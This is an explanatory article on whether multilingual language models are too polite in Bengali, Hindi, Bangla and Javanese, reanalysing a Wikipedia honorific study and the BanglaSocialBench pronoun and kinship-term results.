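# Cultural bias in multilingual language models: is excessive politeness in low-resource languages unfair?

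## How languages mark respect, and what it means for a model to be too polite

The Hindi translation of "She is a doctor" depends on whether the speaker wants to show the doctor respect. The respectful version is *ve chikitsak hain*, with a pronoun and verb that are plural in form. The plain version, *vaha chikitsak hai*, uses the singular. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to show that speakers must choose between the two, because Hindi has no neutral third option. English grammar instead requires the speaker to reveal the doctor's sex, which the Hindi pronouns leave open.

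Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face this choice whenever they write Hindi, and comparable choices in Bengali, Javanese, Persian and many other languages. Their output is often too plain or too ceremonious compared with what local speakers would say. When a model shows more respect than a language's speakers would, has it only made a mistake, or has it also treated them unfairly? And should the remedy be to make it behave as the community expects its own members to behave?

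Most of the relevant measurements come from languages with tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and a moderate amount of digital text. There is little evidence about the languages with the least text, and most claims about them are extrapolation.

### Honorifics, address forms and registers

An honorific is a word or grammatical form that marks respect for the person addressed or spoken about. The Hindi sentence marks respect for the doctor, who need not be in the room. A Japanese verb ending can instead mark respect for the listener. For example, a speaker who mentions that a younger brother will come can add *-mas-* to the verb out of courtesy to the listener, not the brother.

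Most honorific pronouns are ordinary pronouns put to a second use. Wang's *Honorifics without [hon]* surveys 120 languages and finds that they show respect with plural, third-person or indefinite forms. French speakers address one respected person with the plural *vous*. Italians switch to the third person, so a polite "are you happy?" is literally "is he happy?" In Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan, the polite "you" is literally "someone". No language in the survey makes a pronoun more respectful by changing it to the singular or the second person. Wang proposes that speakers avoid referring directly to people they respect, and that all of these forms refer less directly.

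An address form is the pronoun, kinship term or title that a speaker uses for the person spoken to. Vietnamese speakers often use nouns such as *anh* (elder brother) and *ông* (grandfather) where English speakers would say "you". Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, a chapter of an atlas of the world's languages, compares the words for "you" in 207 languages. In 136, the pronoun does not mark politeness. Another 49 have two levels of politeness, as French does, 15 have more than two, and in 7, polite speakers mostly avoid the pronoun. The sample has a disproportionate number of languages from Europe and East Asia, where such distinctions are common; in a better balanced subset, about three quarters of languages have none. Systems with more than two levels are rare and cluster in South Asia, where Hindi, for example, has an intimate, a familiar and a formal "you".

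A person can know every form a language has for marking respect and still not know when to use each one. French and German both have a familiar and a polite "you", but Helmbrecht points out that a new son-in-law in France keeps calling his mother-in-law *vous*, while in Germany he calls her *du*, the familiar form. A rule learned from one language can therefore fail in a neighbouring one with similar grammar.

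A register is a variety of a language tied to a kind of situation, such as formal writing or talk among friends. In Javanese, speech styles differ even in basic vocabulary. "I see you" is *aku weroh kowe* in the basic style and *kulo sumerep sampeyan* in the polite one. A still higher style keeps the verb *sumerep* but changes both pronouns again. Formality and politeness overlap, but Srinivasan and Choi (2022) found that neither could substitute for the other in *TyDIP*, a collection of politeness ratings in nine languages. Their politeness classifier did tend to rate the formal version of a given sentence as more polite.

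English also has many ways to be polite, but most are optional words and phrases such as "please", "could you possibly" and "sir". Without them, a sentence is still grammatical and fairly neutral. Roger Brown and Albert Gilman describe a young academic who has just joined the faculty and no longer knows what to call the senior professors. "Professor X" now sounds servile, and first names feel presumptuous. In English, he can just say "you" until he feels ready to use first names. Hindi also has optional courtesies, such as the suffix *-ji* after a name, but its pronouns and verbs have no equally neutral forms.

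### What speakers are doing when they are polite

The best-known account of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and reissued it in 1987. It centers on "face", the public self-image that each person wants others to respect. In *Chinese Politeness*, Chen summarizes the theory's division of face into negative face, the wish to act without interference, and positive face, the wish that others should value what one wants. Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. A request intrudes on the hearer's freedom, for example, and a criticism damages the hearer's standing. Politeness is a strategy for reducing these threats. The speaker judges how large the imposition is, how powerful the hearer is and how socially distant the two of them are, and softens the wording to match.

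The Japanese linguist Sachiko Ide objected that this does not describe how Japanese speakers use honorifics. Telling someone that your brother will come threatens nobody's face, but you still have to choose a verb ending. Ide argued that the ending acknowledges the relationship between speaker and hearer, and that the choice is nearly automatic. She called this discernment. According to Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Ide's work and that of Yoshiko Matsumoto became the standard challenge to the claim that face explains politeness everywhere. An earlier study involving Ide had described the difference as one of degree, with Japanese relying mainly on discernment and American English mainly on the speaker's own will. Hindi plausibly has some of each, since *-ji* is optional but speakers must choose one pronoun form or another.

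Excessive politeness is a different kind of mistake under each account. If politeness is a strategy for protecting the hearer, too much of it seems like unnecessary protection, clumsy but well meant. If politeness acknowledges social place, the wrong honorific misstates a relationship, even when the speaker means well. Ide's account is also hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot has no age, kin or rank, so it is unclear what place its words should acknowledge.

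*The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (Brown and Gilman, 1960) describes how speakers of European languages choose between a familiar "you", called T (from Latin *tu*), and a polite one, called V (from *vos*). Power produces unequal exchange, so a master says T to a servant and receives V. Solidarity, meaning closeness or likeness, produces equal exchange, with T between intimates and V between strangers. For centuries, power determined the choice when the two conflicted, but by the 1950s solidarity had largely replaced it. Brown and Gilman asked male students visiting Boston about relationships in which the old rule would have prescribed unequal forms, such as customer and waiter or parent and son. Only 11 per cent of the French answers, 12 per cent of the German and 27 per cent of the Italian still followed the power rule.

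V can therefore mean either "you rank above me" or "you and I are not close", and the hearer has to work out which.

### Why more respect can be worse

Because of that double meaning, being more polite is not always kinder. In Shakespeare's *The Two Gentlemen of Verona*, the friends Proteus and Valentine call each other "thou", the familiar form of the time, until they reach the subject of love, on which they disagree. They then switch to the more polite "you" as their friendship cools. In Marlowe's *Tamburlaine*, the conqueror says "you" to a captive emperor whom he is starving. Brown and Gilman read the courtesy as mockery, since it implies a power that the prisoner has lost. Molière, for comedy, has his would-be refined ladies say V to servants, whom a truly refined person of the period would have called T.

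Modern Europeans seldom play with the forms like this. Informants told Brown and Gilman that people almost never take back a T once they have given it, because doing so would amount to a complete withdrawal of esteem. The only recent case they found came from Germany in 1940, where a prostitute and her client said *du* while they were together and went back to *Sie* when they parted. On this evidence, a German speaker would take it as a snub if a chatbot drifted from *du* to *Sie* halfway through a conversation.

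The evidence comes from plays, letters and 81 questionnaires filled in by young men from professional families. All of it concerns European languages, so it cannot show that an unnecessary honorific sounds cold in Bengali or Javanese. Wang gives some reason to expect that it does, because the vagueness that makes these forms respectful also creates distance in unrelated languages on several continents. Only speakers of each language can say how much distance they hear and whether it bothers them.

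Showing too little respect is a more familiar danger than showing too much. Although the rules for honorifics vary enormously, Wang reports that leaving out an expected one is inappropriate or offensive in every case. Mukherjee and colleagues add that omitting honorifics for admired figures in Hindi or Bengali can bring public backlash. These risks give developers a reason to make a model lean towards deference when in doubt. That may well be right with strangers, but the case is weaker when the model is writing a message to the user's sister.

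### Three kinds of error

Whether a model's level of politeness is an error depends on the local norm, which is what members of a language community expect or accept in a given situation. Over-application means using a more respectful or ceremonious form than they accept, and under-application means using a less respectful or ceremonious one than they require. People often accept more politeness than they require, so a model can differ from the most common local usage without being wrong.

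Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they compare a model's behaviour with a baseline of human usage or judgement. If a model uses honorifics more often than Wikipedia does, it may be over-applying them, or Wikipedia may be a poor guide to what readers want. Mukherjee and colleagues found a gap of this kind in Bengali and called it only a "possible overextension of politeness norms".

Human ratings are an imperfect measure of politeness too, because raters often disagree. Srinivasan and Choi had bilingual raters score requests for politeness, and the raters' scores correlated at 0.46 on average in their native language and 0.36 in English. Native speakers are therefore the better judges, but they are still far from unanimous. In *Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues, 2023), native speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese rated short exchanges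 between Wikipedia editors on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.186, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some errors do not lie on the scale from plain to respectful, because the wording is polite but the request itself is inappropriate. Havaldar and colleagues give the example of an editor who thanks another editor, asks them to please stop editing as soon as possible, and adds that this would be much appreciated. They ran the English text and a direct Chinese translation through a language model trained to classify politeness, and it labelled only the Chinese version impolite. A bilingual speaker explained that Chinese norms do not usually allow such a blunt instruction to a stranger. This sentence pair and one speaker's comment illustrate the error but do not show how common it is.

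Adding or removing honorifics would not fix a mistake like that. It also would not help a guest who accepts a host's first offer with warm thanks where custom calls for refusing it. A test that counts polite words would score both mistakes well.

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it, but researchers often use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 research papers and found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but some papers meant a shortage of money, experts or software, and others meant a small number of speakers. Quechua counted as low-resource even though it has millions of speakers in South America. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) criticizes researchers for applying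 the label even to Japanese and Dutch, apparently by comparison with English.

Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, sort languages by the datasets available in 2020. English is in a category of its own. Six languages, including Spanish and Mandarin, are high-resource. Hindi and Bengali, despite their hundreds of millions of speakers, are among a few dozen medium-resource languages, which have perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth as much data as English. Hundreds of languages are low-resource, and thousands have almost no data. Guaraní, which most of Paraguay's roughly seven million people speak, has hardly any. The clean text available in such languages often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible or parliamentary records, which show little about how friends address each other.

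The lowest-resource languages are also the hardest to study. Mukherjee and colleagues began with the hundred largest Wikipedias and identified eleven languages whose grammar can require a choice between respectful and plain forms for a person spoken about, including Nepali, Javanese and Bishnupriya Manipuri. They studied only Hindi and Bengali, for which they had reliable native speakers. Srinivasan and Choi wanted low-resource languages where possible, but they needed active Wikipedia discussion pages and raters they could recruit online. Havaldar and colleagues chose their four languages partly because all of them are high-resource. Recent work follows a similar pattern. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which tests how models respond to polite and rude prompts, covers English, Hindi and Spanish. A finding about Bengali, which has some 237 million native speakers and a large Wikipedia, is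 weak evidence about a much lower-resource language such as Guaraní.

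## Bengali and Hindi biographies: the study that reported overextended politeness

Bengali writers face the same choice as Hindi writers. In the Bengali for "Rabindranath Tagore founded Visva-Bharati", the verb has to show whether the writer respects Tagore, and a pronoun in the next sentence would be either the respectful *tini* or the plain *se*. Neither pronoun shows the person's sex, according to *Chapter 2.4* of an online textbook from Michigan State University.

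Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often Wikipedia editors use respectful forms in Bengali and Hindi, then tested six language models on similar material. Several models used more honorifics in Bengali than Wikipedia did, which they call a possible "overextension of politeness norms". The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the paper's discussion swaps the Wikipedia figures for the two languages and so makes the Bengali excess look larger than it was. With the right figure, the excess nearly vanishes for OpenAI's GPT-4o but remains for Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Indian model Krutrim. Errors in the automatic labelling could shrink it further.

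### How the study worked

Mukherjee and colleagues chose Wikipedia as a middle ground between newspapers, which may use more honorifics than ordinary writers do, and social media, where people may use fewer. Wikipedia has no clear rules on honorifics in Bengali or Hindi, so editors decide for themselves. The researchers also looked at 100 articles each in Japanese and Korean, but dropped both languages because the articles mostly used neutral forms.

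They collected articles about a single person, deity, animal or fictional character, and randomly sampled a little over 10,000 in each language. More than 95 per cent were about humans. GPT-4o then read the first paragraph of each article and labelled its pronouns and verbs as honorific or non-honorific. It also recorded eight attributes of the subject:

- the type of being, such as a human or a god
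- reputation (famous, infamous or controversial)
- age group
- gender
- cultural origin, meaning whether the subject comes from the population that speaks the language
- whether the subject is real, fictional or mythological
- whether the subject is alive or dead
- whether the subject lived before or after 1800

Two native speakers of each language checked 100 articles. The researchers also asked them which forms they would use themselves if writing about the same subject for a general online audience. The study's two human baselines are therefore what Wikipedia's editors wrote and what these four speakers preferred.

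The six models performed four tasks: writing about a subject with or without a name, and translating a text with or without a name. A model translating from English has no honorifics to copy and must choose the level of respect itself. Names can reveal a person's sex, fame and origin, so without one a model has less information and its choice is closer to a default.

Mukherjee and colleagues give the number of subjects the models wrote about as both 1,000 and 10,000, and their total of 40,000 outputs fits either. Four tasks for 10,000 subjects would produce 40,000 outputs, but so would four tasks for 1,000 subjects in two languages if each prompt ran five times. The published version's abstract gives 1,000, which is probably right. Even 1,000 subjects would be enough to estimate an overall rate to within a few percentage points.

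A simple way to compare a model with a baseline is the signed gap:

signed gap = model's honorific rate − baseline honorific rate

A positive gap suggests that a model overuses honorifics, and a negative gap suggests that it underuses them. Neither is conclusive, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that wrongly gave honorifics to a hundred villains and wrongly withheld them from a hundred poets would have the same overall rate as one that made neither mistake.

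For the same reason, the gap cannot show whether a model uses honorifics consistently within a single text. *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice* (Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as part of its evidence that models use honorifics inconsistently in Bengali text. Models may well be inconsistent, but a difference in overall rates is not evidence that they are.

### Correcting the baseline

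In the study's data, GPT-4o labelled 9,136 of 10,554 Bengali articles (86.6 per cent) and 8,360 of 10,731 Hindi articles (77.9 per cent) as honorific. Mukherjee and colleagues swap the two percentages when they discuss their results. Only the percentages given here fit the study's main conclusion about Wikipedia, that honorifics are more common in Bengali.

The correction lowers every Bengali gap by 8.7 points and raises every Hindi gap by the same amount. If a model used honorifics in 90 per cent of its texts in both languages, the swapped figures would show it exceeding Wikipedia by 12.1 points in Bengali and 3.4 in Hindi. The correct figures would reverse this, giving 3.4 points in Bengali and 12.1 in Hindi.

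This is why GPT-4o's apparent excess in Bengali nearly disappears. Llama, Qwen and Krutrim still use honorifics more often than Bengali Wikipedia does, but by at most 13.4 points, since no model can use them more than 100 per cent of the time.

The Bengali gaps are smaller again when measured against the native speakers' preferences. The speakers preferred honorifics for about 91 per cent of subjects in Bengali and 81 per cent in Hindi, somewhat more than Wikipedia's editors used in each language. By this standard, the hypothetical model's 90 per cent rate would be one point too low in Bengali and nine points too high in Hindi.

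Preferences are arguably the better baseline, because they show what speakers want and not just what editors wrote. But they come from two people per language, who considered only 100 subjects. They also said what they would write, not what they would accept from someone else. A Bengali speaker who would use plain forms for a teenage actor might not mind an article that used respectful ones. Even a model that clearly exceeded 91 per cent might therefore not be over-applying honorifics.

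The models' subjects also differed from Wikipedia's in cultural origin. The models wrote about a balanced set, while 62 per cent of the subjects in the Hindi Wikipedia sample and 53 per cent in the Bengali one were native. Editors use fewer honorifics for foreigners, so a balanced set of articles would have a slightly lower baseline. The difference is about one point in Hindi and less in Bengali, by a rough calculation from the study's estimates. Comparing each model's text with the Wikipedia article about the same person would be safer.

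### How many honorifics GPT-4o missed

The baseline also depends on how well GPT-4o labelled the articles. It did much better than the other models the researchers tried, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama, whose labels matched the native speakers' at best slightly more often than chance. GPT-4o agreed with the native speakers on 93 per cent of the Hindi articles but only 85 per cent of the Bengali ones, although the two Bengali speakers agreed with each other on 98 per cent.

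Most of GPT-4o's Bengali errors were honorific articles that it failed to label as honorific. Its precision, the share of its honorific labels that were correct, was 0.97 judged against one speaker and 0.99 against the other. Its recall, the share of honorific articles that it found, was only 0.85, so it missed about one in seven. The true Bengali baseline is therefore probably higher than 86.6 per cent.

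A standard correction estimates how much higher:

corrected rate = observed rate × precision ÷ recall

For Bengali, this gives between 99 and 101 per cent, depending on which speaker's judgements are used. For Hindi, where precision and recall were both about 0.95, it gives about 80 per cent, close to the original figure. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report these results, which are calculated from a small validation sample. A rate of 101 per cent is impossible, so GPT-4o must have made such errors less often in the full Bengali collection than in the 100 articles that the speakers checked.

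The agreement statistics suggest a more modest correction. They imply that the Bengali speakers labelled about 90 of the 100 articles as honorific, while GPT-4o labelled about 77. GPT-4o labelled 86.6 per cent of the whole collection as honorific, so the sample was not very typical. With so few articles, the 90 per cent figure also has a margin of error of about six points either way.

| Possible baseline | Bengali | Hindi |
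|---|---|---|
| Swapped figures in the discussion | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| Wikipedia, as GPT-4o labelled it | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| Native speakers' preferences | about 91% | about 81% |
| Wikipedia, corrected for precision and recall | about 99–101% | about 80% |

If nearly all Bengali Wikipedia articles use honorifics, no model can use them much more often, and the overextension disappears. If the true figure is closer to 90 per cent, a model that almost always used them would still exceed Wikipedia's rate by up to ten percentage points.

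The labelling may also have missed honorifics in the models' texts. If it missed them as often as it did in Wikipedia's, the models' true rates are higher too, and part of the excess could remain. Native speakers would need to label a few hundred articles and a few hundred model outputs by hand to find out. Until then, the evidence that Llama, Qwen and Krutrim over-apply honorifics in Bengali is suggestive at best.

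The Hindi baseline is more secure because all three estimates are between 78 and 81 per cent. It also leaves more room for a model to exceed it, so Hindi would be the better language for detecting over-application.

### Who receives respect on Wikipedia

Honorific use differs greatly between subjects, which the overall rates don't show. Mukherjee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each attribute changes the odds of an honorific. A positive coefficient means that honorifics are more likely, and a negative one means that they are less likely.

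| Subject | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Infamous | −0.97 | −1.42 |
| Aged 60 or over | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Under 18 | −0.89 | −0.66 |
| Native | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Foreign | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Male | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Female | 0.22 | −0.15 |

Speakers of either language would expect some of this. Older people receive honorifics in about 94 per cent of Bengali articles and 87 per cent of Hindi ones. Articles in both languages omit honorifics for Reginald Dyer, the British officer associated with the Jallianwala Bagh massacre of 1919, and for Lord Lytton, a British viceroy whom the researchers give as an example of how editors treat foreigners. Lytton's part in colonial rule may matter as much as his nationality.

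The estimates for reputation and youth are based on few articles. GPT-4o classed about 97 per cent of the Hindi subjects as famous and only 83 as infamous. It found fewer than 70 subjects under 18 in each language. A random sample of 100 Hindi articles would contain about one infamous person, so the native speakers' apparent reluctance to honor the infamous may reflect their opinion of very few people.

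There is more data on gender, with articles on more than 2,700 women in each language. Hindi articles use honorifics for about 82 per cent of men and about 68 per cent of women. In Bengali, the figures are about 88 and 85 per cent, so a woman with a Bengali article is slightly more likely to receive an honorific than a man with a Hindi one.

The regression coefficients point to the same difference. The odds of an honorific are about twice as high for a man as for a woman in Hindi, and about 1.2 times as high in Bengali.

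Mukherjee and colleagues mention Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani education campaigner, and Rubina Ali, an Indian actor, who both receive honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi. These are imperfect examples of gender bias, because both became famous as children and editors may have first written about them in the plain forms suited to a child. The study also did not record profession or social class. If Hindi editors use honorifics more often for politicians than for actors, and more of the women than the men are actors, part of the gender gap would come from profession, though the gap could still be harmful.

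The Hindi speakers who gave their own preferences treated men and women almost alike, with coefficients of 0.12 and 0.09. The sample probably included fewer than 30 women, so this is weak evidence about Hindi speakers in general, but it gives some reason to doubt that the gap on Wikipedia reflects what readers want. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the gap may mirror a bias in society and recommend that Wikipedia adopt honorific guidelines for each language.

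### Whether the models repeat the pattern

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the models' preferences differed from those of Wikipedia's editors, and that the differences varied with the task, the language and the attributes of the subject. No single statement about gender therefore covers all six models. The tables of the models' results are easy to misread because their captions describe regression coefficients for gender as percentages. A value of 0.3 for men does not mean that men received honorifics 30 per cent of the time. To find a gender gap, a reader has to compare the male and female coefficients for the same model, language and task.

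A model that uses honorifics for nearly everyone cannot differ much in how often it uses them for men and women, so over-application can hide a gender bias or remove it. To match Hindi Wikipedia, a model that used honorifics for everyone would have to stop using them for about 18 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women. Its signed gap would fall to zero, but it would also have the editors' gender gap. Whether a model should copy a community to that extent is a separate question from whether it matches the baseline.

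## Bangla forms of address: models that choose the formal pronoun too often

The study of Bengali and Hindi biographies relied mainly on Wikipedia to show what respect people expect, and it left out the pronouns people use to address each other. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tests models on those pronouns. Native speakers in Bangladesh, who usually call the language Bangla, wrote hundreds of short scenes and decided which word for "you" each speaker would use. Twelve language models then chose a pronoun for the same scenes. The best model chose an unacceptable pronoun about one time in seven, and the worst about two times in five. The models' mistakes were too formal much more often than too familiar.

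### Three words for "you"

Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is the most formal, and speakers typically use it for elders, people in authority and strangers. *Tumi* is for peers and is also polite when speaking to someone younger. *Tui* is intimate, common among siblings and close friends and when talking to children. The verb changes with the pronoun, so speakers still have to choose a form when they leave the pronoun out.

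In one of the benchmark's scenes, an elderly woman affectionately asks her sister's young daughter a question. Suppose she asks whether the girl has eaten. *Tui kheyechish?* is how close family often speak to a child. *Tumi kheyecho?* is still affectionate but a little more measured. *Apni kheyechen?* is grammatical, but it is the form for a stranger or a superior, so the niece might take it as a joke or wonder what she had done wrong.

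*Tui* carries the opposite risk, since a stranger could find it insulting. For this reason, the textbook from Michigan State University advises new learners to use only the two higher forms. That advice is sensible for a visitor to Dhaka but worse for anyone writing the aunt's dialogue, because it rules out one of the words she is most likely to use.

Age alone does not determine the pronoun either. In another scene, a boy leans close to his grandmother and asks why she hasn't told him a story that day. Her age is a reason for him to use *apni*, but they are close, which favors *tumi*.

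### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 1,719 items, of which 590 are about pronouns. Another 392 are about kinship terms and titles, 345 are puzzles about family relationships, and 392 are about customs, such as pressing food on a guest who has politely refused it. Six lifelong residents of Bangladesh, four Muslim and two Hindu, wrote the items from scratch so that models could not have memorized the answers.

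The pronoun scenes take place in families, offices, hospitals, schools and universities, and everyday social encounters. They vary in the speakers' relative ages and sexes and in the conversation's tone and purpose. Each prompt is a question, entirely in Bangla, about how one character would conventionally address the other. The model answers with a single letter that stands for *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*.

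Two annotators judged each scene independently. They gave a main pronoun and, where appropriate, a second one that would also be acceptable. In the final version, 433 scenes have one accepted answer and 157 have two. A model that guessed at random would be right a third of the time on the first group and two thirds of the time on the second:

chance accuracy = (433/590 × 1/3) + (157/590 × 2/3) = 42.2%

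This test accepts a second answer, so a model is marked wrong only when it picks a form the annotators rejected, not merely because its choice is less common. This makes it a better measure of whether models overuse the formal pronoun than the comparison with Wikipedia.

The annotators did not always agree. Sijan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The overall figure was 0.82, but for the main pronoun it ranged from 0.79 in hospital scenes to 0.64 in everyday social encounters. Senior annotators settled the disagreements, and the team revised or removed scenes that remained ambiguous. It dropped about 13 per cent of all drafted items for ambiguity or weak cultural grounding, so the remaining scenes are probably clearer than the situations people meet in real life.

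The answers also represent a particular group of speakers. The annotators all had at least a college education, and none came from India, which has tens of millions of Bengali speakers. Many of the scenes specify an urban setting, and the annotators judged by the standard colloquial language, although regional varieties such as Sylheti and Chittagonian can have different conventions. In one scene, a teenage boy asks an elderly cobbler to clean his shoes. The cobbler's age calls for respect, but some customers may show him less because of his low-status job, and a cobbler might answer differently from a graduate student.

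### How well the models chose

Sijan and colleagues' main accuracy figures combine pronouns with kinship terms and titles. The first two columns below separate them, with figures calculated from the expected error counts in the study's statistical tests.

| Model | Pronouns | Kinship terms and titles | Family puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 75% | 92% |
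| GPT-4o | 83% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 73% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 77% | 40% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 73% | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 25% | 32% |
| Random guessing | 42% | 25% | 25% |

With 590 scenes, each pronoun score has a margin of error of three or four points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Every model did better than chance, but even the best made about 85 mistakes.

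Models that reason well about family relationships do not necessarily choose the right pronouns. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved twice as many of the family puzzles as its smaller predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5, but the two scored the same on pronouns. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B had the top pronoun score despite getting more than half the puzzles wrong. A model can use logic to work out that someone is your father's sister's daughter, but to know what to call her it needs to know how people talk.

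### Too formal, and mostly with younger people

Sijan and colleagues found that models were too polite substantially more often than they were not polite enough. A binomial test, which can also check whether a coin is fair, shows how uneven these errors must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4o made 99 pronoun errors. If each were equally likely to be too formal or too familiar, about 50 would be too formal, and a split of 60 to 39 or more lopsided would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

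An even split is an imperfect baseline, because even a model that guessed at random would tend to make whichever mistake the scenes allow more often. When *apni* is the only accepted answer, a model can err only by being too familiar, and when *tui* is, only by being too formal. It would be more informative to count how often a model was too formal in the scenes where it could have been, and do the same for excess familiarity.

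The order of the options may also have inflated the result. The prompt template and the published sample scenes both list *apni* first, and language models sometimes favor an option because of its position. A model that favored the first option would appear too polite. This probably matters more for the weaker models than for those that were right 85 per cent of the time. Shuffling the options would show how much of the effect remains.

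The errors were especially common in informal settings and when an elder addressed someone younger. They were less common in offices and educational institutions, and when a younger person addressed an elder.

Sijan and colleagues checked these patterns with chi-square tests, which compare the errors in each category with the number expected if the category made no difference. GPT-4o got 17 per cent of all the scenes wrong, so the expected numbers were about 34 errors in the 200 everyday social encounters and 8 in the 50 hospital scenes. The test statistic is larger the further the real counts are from the expected ones. GPT-4o's statistic for setting was 27.2, above the 9.5 needed for statistical significance. Relative age and setting were significant for all twelve models, tone for only two, and the characters' sexes for none.

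A preference for *apni* would explain the age pattern. A model that always answered *apni* would usually be right when a clerk spoke to a senior official and wrong when an aunt spoke to her niece. The pattern therefore fits the finding of excess politeness, but it is not independent evidence for it, because the same preference would produce both.

The models answered most scenes correctly, although most of their errors were too formal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86 of the 590 scenes wrong, so it was too formal in at most 15 per cent of them. DeepSeek V3.1 was too formal in at most 31 per cent. Some of these errors may also have been mild. A mother who says *tumi* to her son when only *tui* is acceptable is too formal by one step, and one who says *apni* is too formal by two.

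Despite these doubts, this evidence that models overuse the formal pronoun is stronger than the evidence from the biographies, because it relies on native speakers' answers rather than another model's labels.

### When more than one pronoun is acceptable

The study also examined the models' confidence in their choices. Six of them provide a probability for each possible answer. If a model gives *tumi* 70 per cent and *tui* 30 per cent, its top probability is 0.70. One might expect a lower top probability in the 157 scenes with two accepted pronouns than in the 433 with one.

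Five of the six models typically put almost all their probability on one pronoun, whether or not another was acceptable, with a median top probability of 1.00 in both groups of scenes. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose median was 0.54 in the scenes with two acceptable answers. It was also the least accurate of the twelve models, so its uncertainty may come from poor knowledge of Bangla rather than from having learned that usage varies.

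Sijan and colleagues conclude that the models fail to reflect the variation that human annotators recognize. That reasonably describes the probabilities, but it does not show that the models cannot identify the second pronoun as acceptable. Because the prompt requires the conventional form and one correct letter, a Bangla speaker who knew that an aunt could say either *tui* or *tumi* might also give the same answer every time. Asking separately whether each pronoun is acceptable would be a better test.

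The difference matters when a model edits someone else's writing. If it treats *tumi* as the only correct choice, it may wrongly change *tui* to *tumi* in a message between sisters.

### Kinship terms from the wrong community

Bangla speakers often address people with kinship terms instead of names, and some of these terms differ by religion. Muslims typically call a father's sister *fupu* and a mother's sister *khala*, while Hindus typically call them *pishi* and *mashi*. Speakers also use many kinship terms for neighbors, shopkeepers and strangers.

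To test whether models use the right community's terms, Sijan and colleagues stated a character's religion in some prompts and implied it in others with a name such as Arnab Roy, which is culturally Hindu. They also asked models to supply a term instead of choosing one from a list. Native speakers checked every apparent mix-up.

Most models gave Hindu characters Muslim terms more often than they gave Muslim characters Hindu terms. Of GPT-4o's 47 substitutions, 42 gave Hindu characters Muslim terms, as did 51 of DeepSeek V3.1's 56. The imbalance was statistically significant for all twelve models except Gemma 3 12B. One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but it conflicts with the rest of the analysis and is probably a mistake.

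About nine in ten Bangladeshis are Muslim, and the prompts asked for Bangladeshi usage, so the models may default to the majority's vocabulary even when a name or an explicit statement indicates that the family is not Muslim. This is a different problem from excess politeness. *Fupu* and *pishi* are equally respectful, but using *fupu* for a Hindu family misidentifies them as Muslim. Moving a model closer to average Bangladeshi usage would not help, because the error comes from applying the majority's usage to everyone.

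### Talking to users and writing for them

The pronoun scenes all cover how one character addresses another, so they do not show which pronoun a chatbot uses for its own user or which one the user would like. *Apni* is the normal pronoun for a stranger, so a chatbot that uses it with an adult it has never met is following the local norm as the benchmark describes it. The results are more relevant to writing that people ask models to do, such as stories, translated subtitles and messages to relatives. A model translating "Have you eaten?" into Bangla has to work out who is speaking to whom before it can choose a pronoun.

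Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than writing a conversation. In *BaSCo*, a 2026 benchmark of social bias in Bangla that covers age and hierarchy, models generally showed less bias when they had to choose from fixed options. If pronouns follow the same pattern, the multiple-choice scores could understate how often models make mistakes in their own writing.

Shuvo and colleagues tested five large models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on longer texts such as job-related letters and applications for school leave. A recurring fault was mixing *apni* and *tumi* within a single document. Formal letters require *apni* throughout because *tumi* is too familiar. A model could therefore choose *apni* too readily when asked about an aunt and her niece, yet fail to use it consistently in a letter to a headmaster.

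Clearer instructions seem to help with the letters. Human raters gave the models' documents 2.15 out of 5 for cultural alignment, which covers the choice between *apni* and *tumi*. When the prompts specified the required format, the score rose to 3.50. The improvement may not carry over to family conversations, which have no standard format.

None of the twelve models in *BanglaSocialBench* is among the newest, and there appears to be no published retest on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but gains within the study varied by task. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 68 to 92 per cent on the family puzzles but by less than four percentage points on pronouns. Sijan and colleagues have released the scenes publicly, so anyone could run them on a current model, preferably with the options in random order.

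## Javanese speech levels: models that fall back on the plainest form

Models chose the formal pronoun too often in Bangla, but they tend to be too informal in Javanese. When they write short conversations, they mostly use the plainest style, even for characters who should be speaking respectfully. Javanese has more than 90 million speakers but relatively little digital text, so this is evidence that models can produce text that isn't respectful enough in a low-resource language.

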